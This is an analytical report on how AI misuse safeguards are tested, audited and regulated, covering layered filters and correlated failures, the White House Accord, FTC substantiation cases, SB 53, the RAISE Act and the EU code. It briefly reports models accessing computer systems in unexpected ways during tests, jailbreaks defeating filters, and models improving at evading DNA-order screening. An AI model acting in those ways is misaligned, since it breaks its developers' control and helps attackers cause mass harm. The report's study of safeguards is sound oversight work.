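GovAI acknowledges that this isn't a complete way to assess safeguards, because current evaluations focus on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results for all of these and indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. A single level would be convenient for a regulator or customer, but its usefulness would depend on how the results are combined. If a service scored 5 out of 5 for its filter, 5 for its identity checks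 and 1 for its monitoring, the average would be 3.7 despite the weak monitoring. The lowest score would be a better guide than the average if weak monitoring alone could let an attacker continue for months, but a worse one if the filter and identity checks would stop that attacker anyway.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 experts on *STREAM*, a standard for reporting tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. Those tests determine whether a model needs strong safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with this standard and found that each included useful details that the others lacked.

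Standards for misuse by customers also offer little guidance on models that only a company's staff can use, such as those in the Hugging Face incident. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report for these models covering two threats: misbehaviour by the AI and misuse by insiders. For each threat, the company would describe the means, motive and opportunity. For example, a monitor reduces the opportunity, and tests that tempt a model to misbehave give evidence about its motives. The paper suggests giving regulators the section on insiders in confidence, because an insider could use it as a guide.

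### When several layers fail together

Nearly all of these proposals rely on several layers of protection. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures from RAND, an American research organisation, that range from controlling dangerous information to restricting the materials for a weapon. Steph Guerra, the lead author of the measures, calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". Adding layers helps, but developers can easily overestimate how much.

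Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first misses 100. If the filters make unrelated mistakes, the second misses 10 of those, so 1% of the total gets past both. But if the second misses half of what the first missed, 50 get past both, or 5%. Testing each filter separately would give a miss rate of 10% in either case.

For two filters with the same miss rate $q$, the share of harmful requests that gets past both is

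$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Miss rate of each filter | Unrelated mistakes | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.45% |

A correlation of 0.1 between the filters' mistakes nearly doubles what gets past the weaker pair and multiplies what gets past the better pair by 11. The better the filters are, the more the result depends on whether they share mistakes, and the harder it is to collect enough misses to find out. For the weaker pair, a developer can run the second filter on the 100 requests that the first one missed. If the second filter misses 50 of them, the share that gets past both is probably between about 4% and 6%.

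Even that figure applies only to requests that nobody has adapted to evade the filters. IAPS (2024), a policy institute, also warned the US standards agency NIST that a common cause can defeat several layers at once. Training two classifiers on the same examples is one such cause, and theft of the model is another, because it defeats every filter on the company's servers.

Different kinds of safeguards are less likely to fail for the same reason. An account ban depends on a user's behaviour over weeks, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse an order without seeing the buyer's chats. But AI may weaken this separation. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind *BioTIER*, reports that models are getting better at tasks such as evading DNA-order screening. A jailbreak that gets past the filter could then also help an attacker get past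 the DNA supplier.

Layering filters can also increase false alarms. If each of two filters wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, the pair blocks between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

Layers with different weaknesses make a single product safer, because an attacker must get past all of them, but across companies it is safer if every model refuses the same things, because an attacker needs only one model to answer. Suppose three companies' models each refuse 90% of dangerous questions. If their refusals are unrelated, someone who asks all three will get an answer to 27% of the questions. If all three refuse the same 90%, that person will get an answer to only 10%. Marshall and colleagues call this kind of shopping around "safeguard arbitrage", and it is a good argument for a shared standard.

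### How strict should a standard be?

Some critics want developers to prove that their safeguards work before releasing a model. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argues that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled and its successors significantly delayed. Other industries are not always this strict. Hospitals kept using the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after an outside test found that it missed two thirds of cases.

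A better argument for strictness is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Nobody can recall instructions for a biological weapon the way a hospital can switch off a bad alert system, and the victims would mostly be people who never agreed to the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) wrote in response to draft American guidance that uncertainty about what powerful models can do may make it inappropriate to release them widely. It also objected that the draft's optimistic language might imply more assurance than anyone can yet achieve.

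Standards also work better if officials agree on them before a crisis. SecureBio wants governments to be able to judge biological capabilities before a release, so that they don't have to decide under pressure. The American government faced this kind of pressure in June 2026, when it restricted Fable 5 three days after its release because of a narrow bypass. With an agreed standard, the government and the developer would have known beforehand how serious a bypass had to be to justify a restriction.

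One objection to requiring strict proof is that it delays useful protection. Suppose a chatbot already in use receives 100 harmful requests a day, and its developer has a new filter that would stop 60 of them. Testing the filter for six more months would let through about 10,800 requests that it could have stopped. This is a strong objection to withholding a filter from a model already in use, but it doesn't justify releasing a new, more dangerous model early, because delaying that release also delays the danger.

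Strict standards also give developers a reason to tune their safeguards to the benchmark. SecureBio forbids companies to train on its evaluations, withholds some tasks, and reports only summary scores so that developers can't work on individual questions. Even with these measures, a standard for safeguards against biological weapons could draw effort away from harms that have no standard. The AI Security Institute has already found that models that resist some kinds of misuse for hours can fail within minutes on others.

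The hardest objection to answer is that strict proof requires more precision than is possible for rare harms. Even how much AI helps an attacker is uncertain. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices tried laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, but so many people in both groups failed to finish that it could easily have missed one, and there were signs of a benefit on individual tasks. The number of attacks is uncertain too. If experts think there could be anywhere from one to 100 a year, the 7.5 expected deaths in the earlier example become a range from 0.75 to 75, and more testing of the filter would not show whether the true figure is above or below the developer's limit.

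MIRI would conclude from this that the developer should not release the model. Clymer and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which very cautious estimates amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, sees a national security risk in both excessive rules, which could slow medical research, and weak ones, which could permit a catastrophe. They disagree about who should bear the consequences of the uncertainty. When thousands of people could die, there is a strong case that the developer should. A standard can put that responsibility on the developer without requiring an estimate of deaths. For example, it could require that a skilled team with current tools fail to find a universal jailbreak in three months, which testers can check.

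A middle position between demanding proof and accepting promises is that a developer may deploy a safeguard on weak evidence if it claims no more than that evidence supports and its decision to release the model doesn't depend on the safeguard. The developer can then use a safeguard that does some good without misleading anyone. For example, a developer could say that its new filter stopped 150 of 200 test requests, that nobody has yet tried to defeat it, and that it would release the model without the filter.

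Google DeepMind's safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro seem to fit this description. According to Marshall and colleagues, the company judged both models to be below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and added safeguards as a precaution. If that judgement is right, the case for release depends on what the models cannot do, and weak evidence about the safeguards is tolerable. But Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the company's alert threshold, the warning stage before the critical level. A later model could cross the critical level with the same safeguards, and the case for releasing it would then depend on them even though nobody had tested them further.

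A developer can also end up relying on a safeguard that it calls a precaution. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous and a 30% chance that its filter would fail against a serious attacker. It might multiply these and decide that the result, 3%, is low enough. If it would not have accepted 10%, its decision depends on the filter, so it needs good evidence for the 30% estimate.

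## Who checks the evidence, and what does the law require?

A standard for safeguards is of little use if only the developer can tell whether its safeguards meet it. An AI developer can release a model without the kind of review that the FDA requires for a pacemaker, and laboratories can't buy the developer's filters and test them, as they do with antivirus products. Most outside checking happens because the developer agrees to it. The law mostly concerns what developers say about their safeguards and whether they follow their own published plans.

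### Four kinds of checking

| | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who publishes | Does anyone recheck repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing, such as Anthropic's use of Anvil | Everything | The developer | The developer | As often as the developer likes |
| Commissioned testing, such as the outside tests of Claude Fable 5.1 | What the contract allows | The developer | The developer, in its system card | Only if it pays for another round |
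| Government testing, such as the British and American tests of Anthropic's filters | Often unreleased versions and design details | Taxpayers | Both sides, without the successful attacks | Yes, if the testing continues |
| Independent audit, such as those six companies have promised the White House | What the contract allows | The developer | The auditor reports to a committee of the board | The company's own team and board are responsible for this |

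Developers know their systems best, but they also decide when to stop testing and what to report. Hiring outsiders only partly solves this. Suppose a filter has a serious flaw that any competent team has a 50% chance of finding. If the developer hires three teams, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one finds nothing, and the developer could publish only that team's report. Requiring developers to announce each test before it begins, as antivirus testers do under their industry's standard, would better protect readers. Unpaid outsiders also matter. Anthropic commissioned the 720 clean tests of Auto Mode, but an independent researcher published the attack that succeeded.

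METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relies on donations rather than fees from developers, but it still depends on developers for access. Delaney and colleagues note that METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before OpenAI released it, although OpenAI may have tested the model for longer internally. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. OpenAI may not have changed anything, but readers cannot know whether it would have approved a very critical report. METR's later review of OpenAI's agent monitoring covered the system only up to 21 July 2026, so readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the repairs since then.

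Government testers don't need a developer's fees either, and some can examine classified subjects. But they can lose staff or political support. The American centre that tested Anthropic's safeguards, originally the US AI Safety Institute, has since changed its name twice and is now called CAISSI. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), its advice to companies, the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staffing have affected the centre's capacity and independence.

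### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The accord's original text set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force.

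| Layer | Its task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Plan announced by 31 December 2026, minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess whether the controls are working | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
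| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | Aims to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, adds that the controls should keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Three of the signatories had disclosed incidents in which models did this during tests.

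The December deadline applies only to hiring an auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies have not agreed on a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. The auditor would then start work up to a month before the company must have its minimum standards in place. If the company writes those standards itself, it can choose ones it already meets.

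The Accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define an auditor's qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest. A firm might help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of its audit. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements for auditors. But her objection is sound, because two companies could truthfully say they had passed an independent audit even if one auditor spent months attacking the filters and the other spent a week reading policies.

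The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. It could still have legal consequences. WilmerHale advises companies to keep their voluntary commitments consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company could face a claim that it had misled its customers if it announced an independent audit of all its safeguards when the auditor had examined only a few.

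### Whether a control exists and whether it works

An audit may show that a company has a safeguard and uses it, but not that the safeguard stops much harm. Suppose the imaginary developer's policy is that every message passes through its chemical-weapons filter and that staff review each flag within a day. An auditor reads the policy, picks 25 days of the year at random, and finds complete filter logs and on-time reviews for all of them. The auditor can report that the safeguard exists and appears to operate as described. The auditor could report this even if the filter were the early version, which stopped only 400 of the chemists' 1,000 requests.

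The 25 days are limited evidence even that the filter was always on. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, it could have been off on up to 11% of days, or about 41 days a year. If it had been off for a week, the auditor would have had about a 62% chance of missing all seven days. Comparing the logs for the whole year by computer would find the gap.

The same check of 25 days would almost certainly have caught an eleven-month gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, but only if the audit included those platforms. If the contract covered only public products, even a careful audit would have missed the gap.

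Testing whether the filter works takes different people and evidence. Chemists have to write new requests, and red-teamers have to try to get past the filter. Their results don't show whether the filter was running last October, so a buyer or regulator needs both kinds of check, and a report that states which one supports each conclusion.

The Accord requires an auditor to assess whether controls are "working", which can be read loosely or strictly. A company could satisfy the looser reading with log checks alone. The stricter reading would require attacks on the safeguards, and new attacks after any repair.

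Some audit products now combine technical tests with an examination of a company's controls. SOC 2 is an established type of report in which accountants examine controls over matters such as security and privacy. One version covers a single date, and another covers how the controls operated over a period. Desai describes a new offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes technical tests repeated every three months. The repeat tests could catch a failed repair or a new weakness, provided the testers change their attacks. Desai adds that technical testers and auditors have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

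### Evidence for advertising claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices in the United States. Under long-standing FTC policy, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before making it. An objective claim is one that evidence could prove or disprove, such as "blocks 95% of attacks". A company normally can't defend such a claim with tests it runs only after the FTC starts asking questions, even if the results support the claim.

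Under a 1984 FTC policy statement, how much evidence a company needs for a claim depends partly on the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would consider enough. A company that says or implies it has a particular kind of evidence, such as a laboratory test, must have at least that evidence.

The FTC applied the rule to Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools and other venues. The FTC's complaint accused Evolv of deceptively advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. Inside Global Tech reports that the complaint also challenged claims that the scanners ignored harmless items and were more accurate and cost-effective than metal detectors. The complaint cited a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife later used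 to stab a student. One miss is enough to disprove a claim to detect every weapon, but not to estimate what share of weapons the scanner detects.

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the first count against Evolv as concerning "false and unsubstantiated" claims. These are different faults. If Evolv had advertised a 90% catch rate without testing it, the claim would have been unsubstantiated even if a later test had confirmed the figure.

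In November 2024, the FTC asked a federal court to approve a settlement that would ban Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons with AI (FTC, 2024). The settlement would also let certain schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It would not require Evolv's scanners to detect any minimum share of weapons.

Workado sold a program meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the detector as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to the National Law Review. An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss" when the agency proposed an order against the company in April 2025.

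The likely cause, also seen in tests of AI filters, is that the detector worked well only on the kind of text it was trained on. Workado said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing effectively. Good results on academic papers could have supported a claim only about academic papers.

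The final order allows Workado to make claims about the detector's effectiveness only if they are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance a year later. CyberScoop reports that the company did not formally admit wrongdoing. There is still no settled standard for competent and reliable evidence about AI products. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects that companies will have to produce information about both testing and training.

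### Could the rule cover a system card?

Neither case concerned a system card, but Section 5 isn't limited to advertisements. A system card can influence customers, especially businesses that compare models before building products on them. Suppose the imaginary developer writes in its card that the filter "blocks 95% of requests for chemical-weapons help". A customer could reasonably read that as a claim about real use. If the developer's only evidence is that the filter stopped 950 of 1,000 test requests, it doesn't have support for that claim. The developer would be much safer reporting the test result and adding that nobody had measured the catch rate in use.

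The rule would apply to some claims in a card more easily than others, because a claim is deceptive only if it is likely to affect customers' decisions. A business that lets an agent read its email clearly cares how often planted instructions succeed, because its own data is at risk. A filter against biological weapons mainly protects people who never use the product, so the FTC might find it harder to show that a false catch rate was likely to influence buyers. Showing this would be harder still for a claim about monitoring the developer's own internal agents, which customers don't buy.

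The rule also can't force a developer to publish anything. It could reward vagueness, because a claim that safeguards are "robust" is harder to disprove than "95% on 1,000 requests". But the FTC looks at what a reasonable customer would understand, and a promise that a filter "prevents" weapons misuse may imply a good deal about its performance even without a number. A developer can also comply with the rule while using a weak safeguard, for example if its filter stops 40% of harmful requests and it says so.

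### California, New York and the European Union

Three newer sets of rules deal directly with advanced AI. Two are laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The third, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
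|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |
| Safeguards | Large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it | Substantially the same | Signatories keep risks acceptable, with safeguards that withstand attack |
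| Evidence | Summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | Substantially the same | A report to regulators justifying release, usually with outside evaluation |
| False statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Substantially the same | Under the AI Act, fines for misleading information supplied on request |

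The two state laws leave the content of the plan largely to the developer. According to Delaney and colleagues, developers must describe how they reduce risk and then follow that description, but neither law sets a minimum standard. If the imaginary developer promised only to run unit tests on its filter every week, it would have to run them, and a court could check whether it had. A developer that promised three months of outside red-teaming would have a much heavier duty. The laws could therefore discourage ambitious promises, although a plan that promised very little would be public and open to criticism.

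Both laws also cover models that only the developer's staff can use. Before using a model extensively inside the company, a developer must review whether its safeguards are adequate. It must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues add that SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

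SB 53's ban on false statements can cover claims that advertising law may not. California doesn't have to show that a statement about a biological-weapons filter affected anyone's purchase, and the ban can apply to a claim about internal monitoring. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. It also covers only catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false claim about how many scams a filter catches would normally fall outside it.

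The European code has more requirements. Signatories must explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation invalid. For the imaginary filter, one such condition might be a public jailbreak that works for more than a week. Signatories must also describe their security measures and protect against sabotage or theft by insiders, including their own models. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity.

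The code allows exceptions to outside evaluation, for example when a signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator or the model is as safe as one already assessed. Developers that haven't signed must still show that they comply with the AI Act, but can do so another way. Delaney and colleagues find it less clear that the Act itself covers models used only inside a company, although several of the code's provisions suggest that it does.

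### Obstacles to outside checking

Some tests would be illegal for almost anyone to run. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes who in the United States may handle child sexual abuse material. AI developers generally may not possess it or train on it, apart from narrow exceptions, and may not generate it even to test a safeguard. Reporting hotlines can hold the material and help train classifiers, but they cannot test whether an image generator will produce more. Law enforcement agencies can legally run that test, but may lack the money and technical skill.

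Developers therefore test harmless substitutes or skip the test. Kale and colleagues tested a substitute by training image generators on separate pictures of people with blonde hair and people wearing glasses. The generators could then produce blonde people wearing glasses, although no training picture showed both. Similarly, if a developer removes abuse images from its training data, a model might still combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children and from adult pornography. An auditor could therefore confirm that the developer had removed the images without learning whether the removal worked. The experiment shows that this risk is plausible, but it can't provide a failure rate for the real material.

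Kale and colleagues recommend that governments let vetted institutions run such tests under secure conditions. People who know how to run the tests would then be allowed to do so. The institutions would also have to protect their staff, since repeated exposure to the material can cause lasting trauma.

For chemical and biological weapons, the specialists who judge a model's answers may not be allowed to discuss classified details with the developer. The government can then report that a filter failed but may be unable to say which answer was dangerous. That makes it harder for the developer to fix the filter.

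Secrecy also limits what the public learns from a check. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but they must explain the removals as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. If a safeguard fails two years later, investigators can compare what the developer knew with what it said, but only for evidence the developer collected.

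Qualified checkers are also scarce. Fully examining a biological-weapons filter takes biologists to judge answers, red-teamers to attack the filter and auditors to check whether it was on. Some of the best candidates work for developers or recently did, which creates the conflicts of interest that Desai wants auditors to disclose. Six companies now have to hire auditors by the same date, and government testers need people with similar skills.

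Even a well-staffed audit can be out of date by the time it ends. An auditor who started on Claude Fable 5 at its release and took three months would have finished at about the time Fable 5.1 appeared. Findings about procedures, such as how quickly staff respond to alerts, might still apply to the new model, but its resistance to attack would need new tests because a change to the model or its filters can allow attacks that previously failed.
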